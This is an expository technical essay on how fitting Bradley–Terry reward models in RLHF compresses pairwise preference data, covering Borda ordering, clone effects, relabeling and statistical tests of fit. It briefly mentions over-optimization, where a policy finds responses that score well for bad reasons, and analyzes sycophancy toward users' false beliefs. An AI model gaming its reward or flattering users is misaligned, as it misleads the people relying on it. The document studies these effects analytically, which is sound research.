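# How Fitting a Scalar Reward Model Changes the Preference Information It Summarizes

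## From pairwise judgments to a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about its answers. A judge reads a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a number. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and train a reward model on it, then optimize the language model against the reward model's ratings.

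A scalar reward model is a network that assigns one number to each prompt-response pair. Fitting it converts a judge's choices between two responses into scores for individual responses, and these scores cannot fully represent some sets of choices.

### How judges compare responses

Most people can tell which of two answers is better before they can write a good one, which is the usual reason for collecting comparisons. An older reason comes from food tasting. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained that some panel members spread their scores over the whole scale while others use only a segment of it. Bradley also quoted two researchers who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples would shrink when a third, better sample was added. A paired comparison avoids most of these problems by asking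 for one decision about two things. However, Bradley acknowledged that ranks obscure the size of a difference.

The interfaces for collecting preferences vary more than the training method does. In Anthropic's early work, a labeler talked with a model and compared two replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers side by side. Arena, a public site for comparing models, lets visitors declare a tie. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the number of points on the scale and the presence of a tie option both change the data. The judge may also be another language model, or an automatic check that ranks a correct solution to a math problem above an incorrect one. In nearly all these cases, the record used for training contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

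### The model, the loss and the policy

The Bradley–Terry model turns these records into scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A on prompt x. The model sets

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If p is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, then the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), equal A's score minus B's. A gap of zero gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1.1 about 75%, and a gap of 2.2 about 90%.

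To fit the scores, a developer usually takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces one number at the end of the response, and adjusts the whole network so that the judges' actual choices become as probable as possible. For a single comparison this means minimizing the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. At each update, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals one minus the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice, so a label to which the model already assigned a high probability barely changes the gap.

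This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant without affecting the fit. The network has to output some level for each prompt, but the comparisons don't determine it. A score of 3 for code written for one prompt and 1 for a poem written for another therefore does not show that the code was the better answer.

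The last step treats the language model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Training searches for the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) under π − β × KL(π, reference policy).

The reference policy is the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets how much that distance costs. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for what people want. A policy that pursues the score without restraint will sooner or later find responses that score well for bad reasons, a failure that Lambert discusses as over-optimization. The free constants do no harm here, since each one adds the same amount to every policy's average. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the same formula but trains the policy on the comparisons without a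 separate reward model.)

### Where the formula came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In his model, a specimen's perceived excellence varies around its most common value each time a person looks at it, and the person reports whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Thurstone defined the scale for a single observer so that these fluctuations follow a bell-shaped distribution, but he had to assume that distribution for a group of observers. The full law allows each specimen a different spread and each pair a different correlation. This leaves more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone worked through five cases of increasing simplicity. The simplest, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation, though Thurstone warned against assuming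 equal spreads without an experimental test.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, with taste tests in mind. They gave each item a positive "worth" and set the probability of choosing item i over item j to w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)). The logarithms of the worths are the scores in the formula above. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, calls the approach a heuristic extension of the two-item case, in which each choice is like the toss of a biased coin. The analysis assumes that judgments are independent and does not allow ties. Ernst Zermelo had found the same formula in the late 1920s while working on chess tournaments.

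In 1959, R. Duncan Luce also derived the Bradley–Terry formula, starting from an axiom about choices from sets of any size. Luce's choice axiom requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same whatever else is available, and it yields the formula when applied to sets of two. The best-known problem with the axiom is the case of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and then an identical blue bus becomes available. Intuitively, the two buses should split the red bus's share of trips, but the axiom implies that the blue bus also reduces the car's share.

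Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect some two dozen derivations of the model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Perhaps the one that best shows what the model assumes is the rule that odds multiply. If judges favor A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, then under the model they must favor A over C by 6 to 1. Thurstone's Case V uses a slightly different curve, but in practice the two models give very similar fits. Both give each item a single score that doesn't depend on which item it is compared with.

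This seems to have worked in food and consumer testing. Bradley reports from long experience that the model usually fits well, and that when it doesn't, one or more of the items often has a characteristic the others lack, which sways judgments whenever that item appears. His experience is more encouraging for comparing four variants of one product than for comparing responses to an open-ended prompt, because those responses can differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else.

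### The preference matrix and its size

A preference matrix gives the probability p(A, B) that a judge prefers response A to response B, for every pair of responses to a prompt. Since p(B, A) = 1 − p(A, B), a matrix for n responses has n(n−1)/2 free probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 free parameters, because it gives each response one score and adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

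| Responses | Free probabilities | Free scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

The last column is (n−1)(n−2)/2, the number of independent ways a full table can depart from the model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the model's economy and its limited expressive power to this reduction.

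Giving each item a single score lets the model estimate preferences for pairs that nobody compared and reduces noise in the estimates for other pairs. Bradley works through a taste test, first published by Otto Dykstra, with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, so a table of separate probabilities would have no estimate for that pair. The fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that about 62% of tasters would choose version 3. The pairs that tasters did compare gave no reason to doubt the model: the test of fit came to 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, about what chance alone produces. Tasters made 58 comparisons between versions 2 and 4, which leaves the raw proportion with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The model reduces this noise by also using each version's results against the others.

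Training a language model on preferences almost requires generalizing from a limited set of comparisons. A prompt has practically unlimited possible responses, so judges will never compare every pair, and the policy keeps generating responses that no judge has seen. A reward model can score these new responses because it learns one function of the text across all prompts.

### Three grades of transitivity

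Real data will rarely satisfy the multiplication of odds exactly, so psychologists and economists have used looser conditions, known together as stochastic transitivity. Each condition applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, and sets a minimum for p(A, C). For example, the conditions apply when p(A, B) = 0.70 and p(B, C) = 0.60.

- Weak: p(A, C) is at least 0.5. A value of 0.55 passes this test and fails the other two.
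- Moderate: p(A, C) is at least the smaller of the two given probabilities, here 0.60. A value of 0.65 passes, though it still fails the strong form.
- Strong: p(A, C) is at least the larger of the two, here 0.70. A value of 0.75 passes all three.

At 0.40, even the weak form fails. Judges then tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a preference cycle.

Bradley–Terry always satisfies the strong form. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) are both zero or more. The gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. Since σ is increasing, p(A, C) is at least as large as both p(A, B) and p(B, C). Fang and colleagues point out that the property extends to a broad family of models built on score differences, including Thurstone's, so switching to another model in that family does not remove the constraint. Probabilities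 can satisfy the strong form without fitting Bradley–Terry. In the triple above, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Their product is 3.5, so Bradley–Terry requires p(A, C) to be 0.778, while the strong form also allows 0.75.

Strong transitivity can fail even when judges' preferences are reasonable. For example, two copies of a translation might differ by one typing error, while a third translation is in another style. Perhaps 95% of readers would prefer the clean copy to the flawed one, but only 52% would prefer the clean copy to the third translation, and 50% would prefer the flawed copy to the third. These preferences contain no cycle and satisfy the moderate form of transitivity, but a single score per translation cannot make the typing error decisive in one comparison and almost irrelevant in another. Scores that match the 95% and 50% figures imply that 95% of readers would also prefer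 the clean copy to the third translation. A preference matrix can represent all three figures because it records the strength of preference separately for each pair.

### Four stages at which information can go

Fitting scalar scores removes preference cycles and pair-specific preference strength. Other information is lost before or after fitting, and changing the reward model will not recover what was lost during labeling.

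Converting a judgment to a binary label discards the strength of the preference. Anthropic collected ratings on an eight-point scale but reduced them to chosen and rejected labels before training the reward model, which Lambert describes as common practice. Meta kept some of this information in Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap when the labeler expressed a stronger preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped this margin term after seeing diminishing improvements from it. Binary labels also discard ties. A labeler who sees no difference must still pick a response, and over many labelers these picks split close to 50%, just as they do when people have strong preferences but are evenly divided. Extensions of Bradley–Terry that assign ties a separate probability have existed since the 1960s, but they help only if the interface recorded the tie.

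Pooling different people's labels removes the record of who disagreed with whom. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in one comparison out of ten, and the second chose it in seven out of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, and the test for a difference among them gave 1.07 on two degrees of freedom, which is no evidence of a difference. The test for disagreement between the judges gave 8.50, a value that chance would exceed less than 2% of the time. The judges did have preferences among the diets, but these were opposed and largely cancelled out when pooled. Thurstone had foreseen this problem, and wrote that moving from one observer to a group was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way".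 A preference matrix for a whole population also pools people's labels, so even a model that reproduced the matrix perfectly would not show this kind of disagreement.

The parameter count becomes a constraint when the scores are fitted. The log-likelihood of a set of comparisons is the sum of each response's wins times its score, minus a term that depends on which pairs the judges saw but not on who won. Given the pairs, the fit therefore depends only on win totals. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. If all three results are reversed, every response still has one win, so the fit is the same, as Hamilton and colleagues show in deriving the model from this property. The direction of a cycle therefore does not affect the scores. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites work that documents cycles in animal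 dominance, competitive games and human judgment. When no setting of the scores reproduces the true probabilities, the model is misspecified. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines what the scores then represent in reward learning.

Training a policy on the scores can largely erase disagreement among judges that the scores themselves preserve. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often, and 60% of judges prefer A. The fitted gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. With β = 1, the trained policy also favors A by 60 to 40. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the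 tenth power, or roughly 58 to 1, so when the trained policy gives one of these two responses, it gives B only about once in sixty times.

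## Working out what a Bradley–Terry fit returns

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model produces scores even when no scores could reproduce the judges' preferences, and one cannot tell from the scores alone whether this has happened. To interpret the scores in that case, suppose that judges have compared the responses so many times that sampling noise is negligible. Any remaining difference between the preference matrix and the fitted probabilities then comes from the model's misspecification.

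### The closest probabilities the model allows

Take a single pair. Judges choose A over B with probability p, and the current scores predict a probability of q. The average logistic loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q).

Part of this loss is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the judges are and would remain even if q were exactly right. The rest is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities:

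KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Only this second part depends on the scores, so fitting them to a whole dataset means minimizing

sum over pairs of w(i, j) × KL(p(i, j), σ(r(i) − r(j))),

where w(i, j) is the share of all comparisons that pit response i against response j. Rattana Pukdee, Nina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The fit therefore converges to a projection, meaning the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. "Closest" here depends on the weights. A pair that judges compare often pulls the scores harder than a pair they compare rarely, and a pair they never compare has no influence at all.

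Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They generated preferences among 16 items from known scores, then made a second version by adding cycles that left the projection unchanged. Small neural networks trained on either version approached the same scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 on the original data and to 0.07 on the altered data. However, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell below 3 percentage points on the original data but was still 6.6 points on the altered data, because more comparisons can't reduce the gap between the projection and the true preferences.

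The projection reproduces the true probabilities if and only if each response can be given a positive worth such that the odds for every compared pair equal the ratio of the two worths. Equivalently, the log-odds must sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the sum for three responses the cycle sum.

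Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are statistically independent. The score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often a response appears as the chosen one to how often it appears as the rejected one. A developer can arrange this independence by having one language model write good answers and another, separately, write bad ones. But the developer learns little about human preferences from an exact fit to such data, because the scores only describe how the two models' outputs differ. Writing the chosen response by editing the rejected one breaks the independence. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning sign of misspecification, though dependent data can still have preference probabilities that satisfy the Bradley–Terry model.

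A neural network adds another constraint because it turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers from which a final layer computes the score. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the avoidable loss exactly into two parts. The first comes from merging responses that judges treat differently, and the second from preferences that no scalar score can fit even among the responses the embedding keeps apart. They show that the second part is at least proportional to an average of squared cycle sums that gives less weight to triples containing a lopsided pair. A richer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by separating responses that form a cycle, and they conclude that the richest embedding may not be the best. But if the richer embedding keeps every distinction the poorer one made, it can reproduce any scores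 the poorer one allowed, so the total loss can go up only because of limited data or imperfect training.

### Predicted wins equal observed wins

At the minimum, a small change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of one pair's term with respect to r(i) is w(i, j) × [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − p(i, j)]. Adding these up over i's opponents and setting the total to zero gives the score equations, one for each response i:

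sum over j of w(i, j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = sum over j of w(i, j) p(i, j).

The left side is the share of wins that the scores predict for response i, and the right side is the share it actually has. The fit must match every response's total wins, but it can be wrong about individual pairs as long as the errors cancel. Suppose there are three responses and judges compare every pair equally often. If the fit understates A's chance against B, it must also understate B's chance against C and C's chance against A by the same amount, so the errors form a cycle. Adding such a cycle to the data changes no response's total wins, and Pukdee and colleagues used this fact to alter their synthetic data.

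When judges compare every pair equally often, the order of the scores has a simple description. The weights cancel, and the right side becomes n−1 times the response's Borda score, its average probability of being preferred to the others. Now add 1/2 to both sides. Since σ(0) = 1/2, this is the same as including a comparison of response i with itself, and the equation becomes

S(r(i)) = 1/2 + (n−1) × Borda score of i, where S(t) = sum over all j of σ(t − r(j)).

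S is the same increasing function of t for every response, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. This completes the proof.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits this result to Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, and notes that it applies when the reward function is unrestricted. A reward that must be a linear function of fixed features cannot always follow the Borda order. When the reward function is unrestricted, the Borda scores determine both the order of the fitted scores and the distances between them, because the equations use no other information about the preferences.

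### A majority favorite that comes second

Suppose 100 people rank three responses to a prompt:

- 55 rank them A, B, C.
- 40 rank them B, C, A.
- 5 rank them C, B, A.

A is the first choice of a majority. It is also the Condorcet winner, since 55 people prefer it to B and 55 prefer it to C. B beats C by 95 to 5. The Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C, so B must come first in the fit if every pair is sampled equally. Solving the score equations with A fixed at zero gives about 0.44 for B and −0.89 for C.

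| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The true and fitted totals match, as they should. A's two probabilities add up to 1.10 in both cases. But each fitted probability is off by about 16 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the result for A against B.

This matrix contains no preference cycle. It satisfies weak and moderate stochastic transitivity but fails the strong form, which would require at least 95% of people to prefer A to C. Its cycle sum is 2.94, the log-odds of B over C, because the other two terms cancel. B ends up first because that ranking gives a lower loss. At the fitted scores, the KL divergences for the three pairs add up to 0.210. If A must score at least as high as B, the best fit gives them equal scores and puts C 1.10 lower, for a total of 0.243. Those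 scores nearly match the 55–45 split between A and B, but they fit the other two pairs less well.

C affects the result even though almost nobody likes it best. Without C, the fit has only the comparison between A and B, and it puts A ahead by 0.20. C is like a slightly worse copy of B. It does exactly as well as B against A but loses to B almost every time, so adding it gives B an easy opponent that A doesn't have. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this clone effect, in which adding similar options changes the winner, among the weaknesses that reward fitting inherits from the Borda rule. The effect seems relevant to language models, since several responses sampled from one model may well include near-copies.

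*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a smaller example, in which five people rank colors. Three rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 of the 15 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley–Terry fit would therefore rank red first, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else.

Whether this outcome is wrong depends on what the score is for. In the 100-person example, nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. A developer who wants responses that few users dislike could reasonably choose B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this tendency of the loss may be one reason trained models can feel like a "safe average". But a developer who reads B's higher score as evidence that most people prefer B to A has the facts backward. If the reference policy produces both equally often, training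 with β = 0.1 widens B's lead to about 83 to 1. (A Nash policy would give A every time.)

### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

The Borda result assumed that judges compare every pair equally often. A cycle shows what can happen when they don't. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so no scores fit exactly. With equal sampling, every response has a Borda score of 1/2, so the three fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for each pair.

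Now suppose judges compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either of the other pairs. The equation for C involves only its two equally weighted comparisons, and its true probabilities add up to one:

σ(r(C) − r(A)) + σ(r(C) − r(B)) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

This holds only if C lies exactly halfway between A and B. Set C to zero, A to t and B to −t. The equation for A is then

10 × [σ(2t) − 2/3] + [σ(t) − 1/3] = 0,

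and its solution is t ≈ 0.29. The scores are 0.29 for A, 0 for C and −0.29 for B. The model now predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, which is nearly right. It also predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, when in fact C beats A 67% of the time. Comparing B with C ten times as often would instead give the order B, A, C, and oversampling the third pair would give C, B, A. Nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more data in the same proportions would only confirm whichever order the sampling produced.

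In language-model training, the pairs usually come from a model. If a policy draws both responses independently, the weight on a pair is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze reward learning under this kind of sampling. The proof above still works with a small change. Response i's own probability appears in every term of its equation and cancels, leaving

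sum over j of π(j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = sum over j of π(j) p(i, j),

where π(j) is the probability that the policy produces response j. The scores then follow a weighted Borda order, which ranks responses by their chance of beating a fresh draw from the policy, counting a draw of the same response as half a win.

A response's reward score depends on which other responses it is compared with and how often. In the 100-person example, the reward model scores A above B only if C makes up less than one ninth of the policy's responses, and it scores B above A if C's share is larger. If a developer trains the policy, samples new pairs from it and fits the reward model again, the order of A and B can change even though no person's ranking has changed.

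### Average scores for two kinds of response

People often use reward scores to compare types of response, for example by asking whether longer answers score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues do this for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse a user's false belief. They divide the possible responses to a prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user, then compare the two groups' average scores. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing response is preferred to a correcting one. The paper gives a counterexample to this equality when the model is misspecified.

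In this example, the reference policy produces two agreeing responses, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, and two correcting responses, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The average log-odds in the direct comparisons favor agreement, at +0.32, but the fitted gap is about −0.07, so the reward model scores correction higher.

The average log-odds is positive because of a single pair, in which the common agreeing response beats the rare correcting one 98% of the time, or 3.9 in log-odds. In the other three direct comparisons, the correcting response wins more often than not. If we average the probabilities instead of the log-odds, agreeing responses win 48.4% of the time. The fitted gap therefore contradicts the average log-odds, but it favors correcting responses, as the simple win rate does. The 100-person example is a clearer case of a reward model contradicting a head-to-head result, because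 A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and still scores 0.44 lower.

The two averages can disagree even when the model is exactly right. Suppose all correcting responses have a score of zero. Nine tenths of the agreeing responses beat them 65% of the time, and the remaining tenth beat them only 0.1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win about 59% of direct comparisons, but their average score is −0.13 because the worst tenth have scores near −7. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible whenever agreeing responses win less than 100% of the time.

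They also bound how far misspecification can lower the fitted gap. Let ε be the average absolute error of the fitted probabilities in comparisons between the two groups, and suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities in those comparisons lie between δ and 1−δ. The fitted gap is then at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1−δ)). If the probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and the average error is 2 percentage points, the gap must be positive whenever the average log-odds in favor of agreement exceed 0.125. The bound is much less useful when some comparisons are lopsided. In the counterexample, δ is at most 0.02, so the bound multiplies the error by at least about 51 and no longer guarantees a positive gap.

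### One label per pair and majority relabeling

Social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual preferences into a group decision, has standard conditions for judging such rules. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, apply four of them to reward fitting:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone who compared A with B preferred A, then A ranks above B.
- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of people rank first comes first.
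- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority results for all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking.
- Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner comes first.

The Borda order guarantees only Pareto optimality, and the 100-person example violates the other three conditions. Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF still works well in practice because developers rarely observe preference probabilities. Labels are expensive, so each pair typically gets one label, from one person. They cite OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, in which a labeler saw four to nine responses to a prompt, enough for 6 to 36 pairs.

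When every pair has a single label, each entry in the observed matrix is 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of opponents it beat. The fit ranks responses by that number. This is the Copeland rule, which normally counts pairwise majorities won. A response that beats every other has n−1 wins, and no other response can have more than n−2, so the fit puts it first. If the labels form a complete ranking, the fit returns that ranking. But three labels that form a cycle give three equal scores, even though each pair's only label favors one of its responses. The single-label case therefore doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality.

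When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels with a single label for the majority's choice. If everyone has a complete ranking, the resulting fit satisfies all four conditions. In the 100-person example, A wins two majorities, B one and C none, so the order is A, B, C. Relabeling also gives every pair equal weight, which removes the effect of oversampling. The three-way cycle then produces a tie no matter how often judges compare A with B. Dong and colleagues cite another remedy, by Hollender and Kraiczy, which reweights the Bradley–Terry loss to ensure Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

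The single-label theorem is correct, but it concerns the winner according to the labels, which may not be the winner among the population. Suppose a different person, chosen at random from the group of 100, labels each pair. A beats both opponents with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. B beats both with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%. C beats both about 2% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25%. A, the Condorcet winner, is therefore less likely to come first than B. If one random person labels all three pairs, A comes first 55% of the time, but the fit then returns only that person's ranking.

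The argument is weaker still because a reward model generalizes across prompts instead of fitting each one separately. If a thousand similar prompts each have responses like A, B and C, with one label per pair, a network that treats these prompts alike is in effect trained on labels that favor A over B about 55% of the time. Its best-fitting scores are the same as before, with B first. The theorem applies to a model that can fit each prompt's labels individually, which in practice would mean memorizing their noise. Xiao and colleagues call the good behavior in the single-label case largely incidental, a result of labeling costs, and recommend majority relabeling for developers who collect several labels per pair.

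Relabeling requires many labels per pair when opinion is close, because the majority among a few labelers is often wrong. With five labels on the pair A and B, the observed majority correctly favors A only 59% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take roughly 270 labels. The theorem also requires a label for every pair. In the three-way cycle, if the comparison between C and A is left out, the remaining labels fit a ranking perfectly with A on top, even though two thirds of judges would choose C over A. Many public datasets compare only two responses per prompt, so the labels for a single prompt can't reveal a cycle or a Condorcet winner among more responses.

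There is also a problem with the scores themselves. In the relabeled 100-person example, A wins both of its comparisons, so its score equation is

σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 2.

Each term is less than one, so no finite scores satisfy this. The loss keeps falling as A's score rises, so the fit never converges. This happens whenever some response wins every label, which is the case where the theorem guarantees that the fit finds a Condorcet winner. The guaranteed order exists only as a limit, unless the developer adds regularization, a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large.

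A penalty of λ times the sum of squared scores solves this without changing the order. It adds 2λr(i) to the left side of each score equation, so the function S(t) in the Borda proof becomes S(t) + 2λt, which still increases with t and is still the same for every response. Stopping the training of a neural network early also limits the scores, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

However, the penalty now sets the distances between the scores. With λ = 0.05, the relabeled example gives 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. With λ = 0.005, the outer scores are 3.39 and −3.39. In both cases A is as far above B as B is above C, because relabeling has turned a 55% majority and a 95% majority into the same label. At the larger penalty, the model predicts an 85% majority for both pairs. A developer who relabels to put A first therefore also trains the policy on these distances, as though A's narrow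 lead over B were as decisive as B's lead over C.

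## Testing whether comparisons fit a single scale

Fitted scores don't show whether the Bradley–Terry model is right, so testing it requires the original comparisons. The tests need different amounts of data, but all of them rely on closed loops, such as three responses that judges have compared in every pairing.

### Adding the log-odds around a loop

The Bradley–Terry model holds only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the earlier example of 100 people whose rankings split 55/40/5, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 2.94 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A. These sum to 2.94, so the model does not hold.

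Luce wrote the same condition without logarithms. *Moderate Utility* interprets it as requiring that three independent choices, one per pair, be as likely to form a cycle in one direction as in the other. In the example, the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.55 × 0.95 × 0.45, or 23.5%. The probability of the reverse cycle is 1.2%. The ratio is 19 to 1, and its natural logarithm is 2.94.

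These are cycles among single choices by different people. The majorities in the example form no cycle, so comparisons can fail this test without a cycle in majority preferences. The size of the sum helps show whether a failure involves such a cycle. If three responses are labeled so that A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, the sum is the log-odds of A over B, plus those of B over C, plus those of C over A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* gives a limit on this sum for each grade of stochastic transitivity.

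| Condition | Requirement for the cycle sum | 55/40/5 example (sum 2.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 0 | fails |
| Strong transitivity | at most the smaller of the first two log-odds (0.20) | fails |
| Moderate transitivity | at most the larger of the two (2.94) | just passes |
| Weak transitivity | at most the two added together (3.15) | passes |

Only a sum above the last limit means that majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

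Observed proportions are noisy, so their log-odds won't sum to exactly zero even when the model holds. An estimate of the log-odds from n independent judgments has a variance of roughly 1/(n p(1−p)), and the variance of the sum is the total of the three pairs' variances. With 100 judgments per pair, the example's sum has a standard error of about 0.54 and lies more than five standard errors from zero. With 10 judgments per pair, the standard error is 1.7 and the same sum could plausibly be due to noise.

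Ten responses form 120 triples, but checking the 36 that contain one fixed response is enough, because every other loop's sum follows from those. If judges skipped some pairs, longer loops can matter. Suppose they compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but not A with C or B with D. No triple is complete, but the four log-odds must still sum to zero if a single scale fits. If the comparisons form no loops, there is nothing to test.

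### Comparing the fit with the full preference matrix

The likelihood-ratio test covers all the loops at once. An analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model, then works out how probable the data would be if each pair had its own probability, equal to the observed proportion. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

2 × sum over pairs of n(i, j) × KL(observed proportion, fitted probability),

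where n(i, j) is the number of judgments on the pair. If the model is right and each pair has enough judgments, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of free scores, which comes to (n−1)(n−2)/2 when judges have compared every pair of n responses. In the taste test that Bradley analyzed, tasters compared five pairs of products and the model had three free scores, which is why that test had two degrees of freedom.

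In the 55/40/5 example, the KL divergences total 0.210. If 100 separate judges compare each pair and their choices match the population's proportions, the statistic is 2 × 100 × 0.210, or about 42, on one degree of freedom. If the model were correct, chance would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases, and a value of 42 or more about once in ten billion. With 10 judges per pair, the statistic would be 4.2, barely enough to reject the model at the 5% level. *Package {eba}* (Wickelmaier, 2025) documents free software that runs this test for the Bradley–Terry model and several more flexible ones.

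The chi-square calculation assumes independent judgments. *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* (Carroll and De Soete) points out that people remember their earlier answers and try to appear consistent, so asking one person the same question 100 times would not meet this assumption. Researchers therefore usually repeat each comparison across people. But if the same 100 people judge all three pairs, their choices on different pairs are correlated, and the usual chi-square threshold may be wrong. Using separate judges for each pair avoids this problem.

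With a very large sample, the test will reject a model that is nearly right. If the fitted probabilities for three closely matched responses are each off by one percentage point, the test statistic will average about 13 with 10,000 judgments per pair. That is highly significant, even though errors this small may not matter. The errors in the fitted probabilities are therefore worth reporting alongside the test. In the 55/40/5 example, these errors are about 16 percentage points.

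### Counting circular triads

When a single judge compares each pair once, every observed proportion is 0 or 1, and the approximations behind both tests break down. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are sets of three items that the judge's choices arrange in a cycle. The count follows from each item's number of wins, w. A triple is circular unless one of its items beats the other two, so for n items

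circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − sum over items of w(w−1)/2.

Kendall and Babington Smith counted circular triads, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They divided this count by its maximum for n items, which is n(n²−4)/24 for even n and n(n²−1)/24 for odd n. Subtracting the result from one gives the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when there are as many circular triads as possible.

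In one of their examples, a dog chose between six foods. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. The formula gives 20 − 15 = 5 circular triads out of a maximum of 8, for a coefficient of 0.375. A random chooser makes any given triple circular with probability 1/4, so it would also produce five circular triads on average. The count therefore provides no evidence that the dog had preferences, although Wickelmaier's manual describes this result as moderate consistency. Reversing a single choice, apple over meat, would leave one circular triad and raise the coefficient to 0.875.

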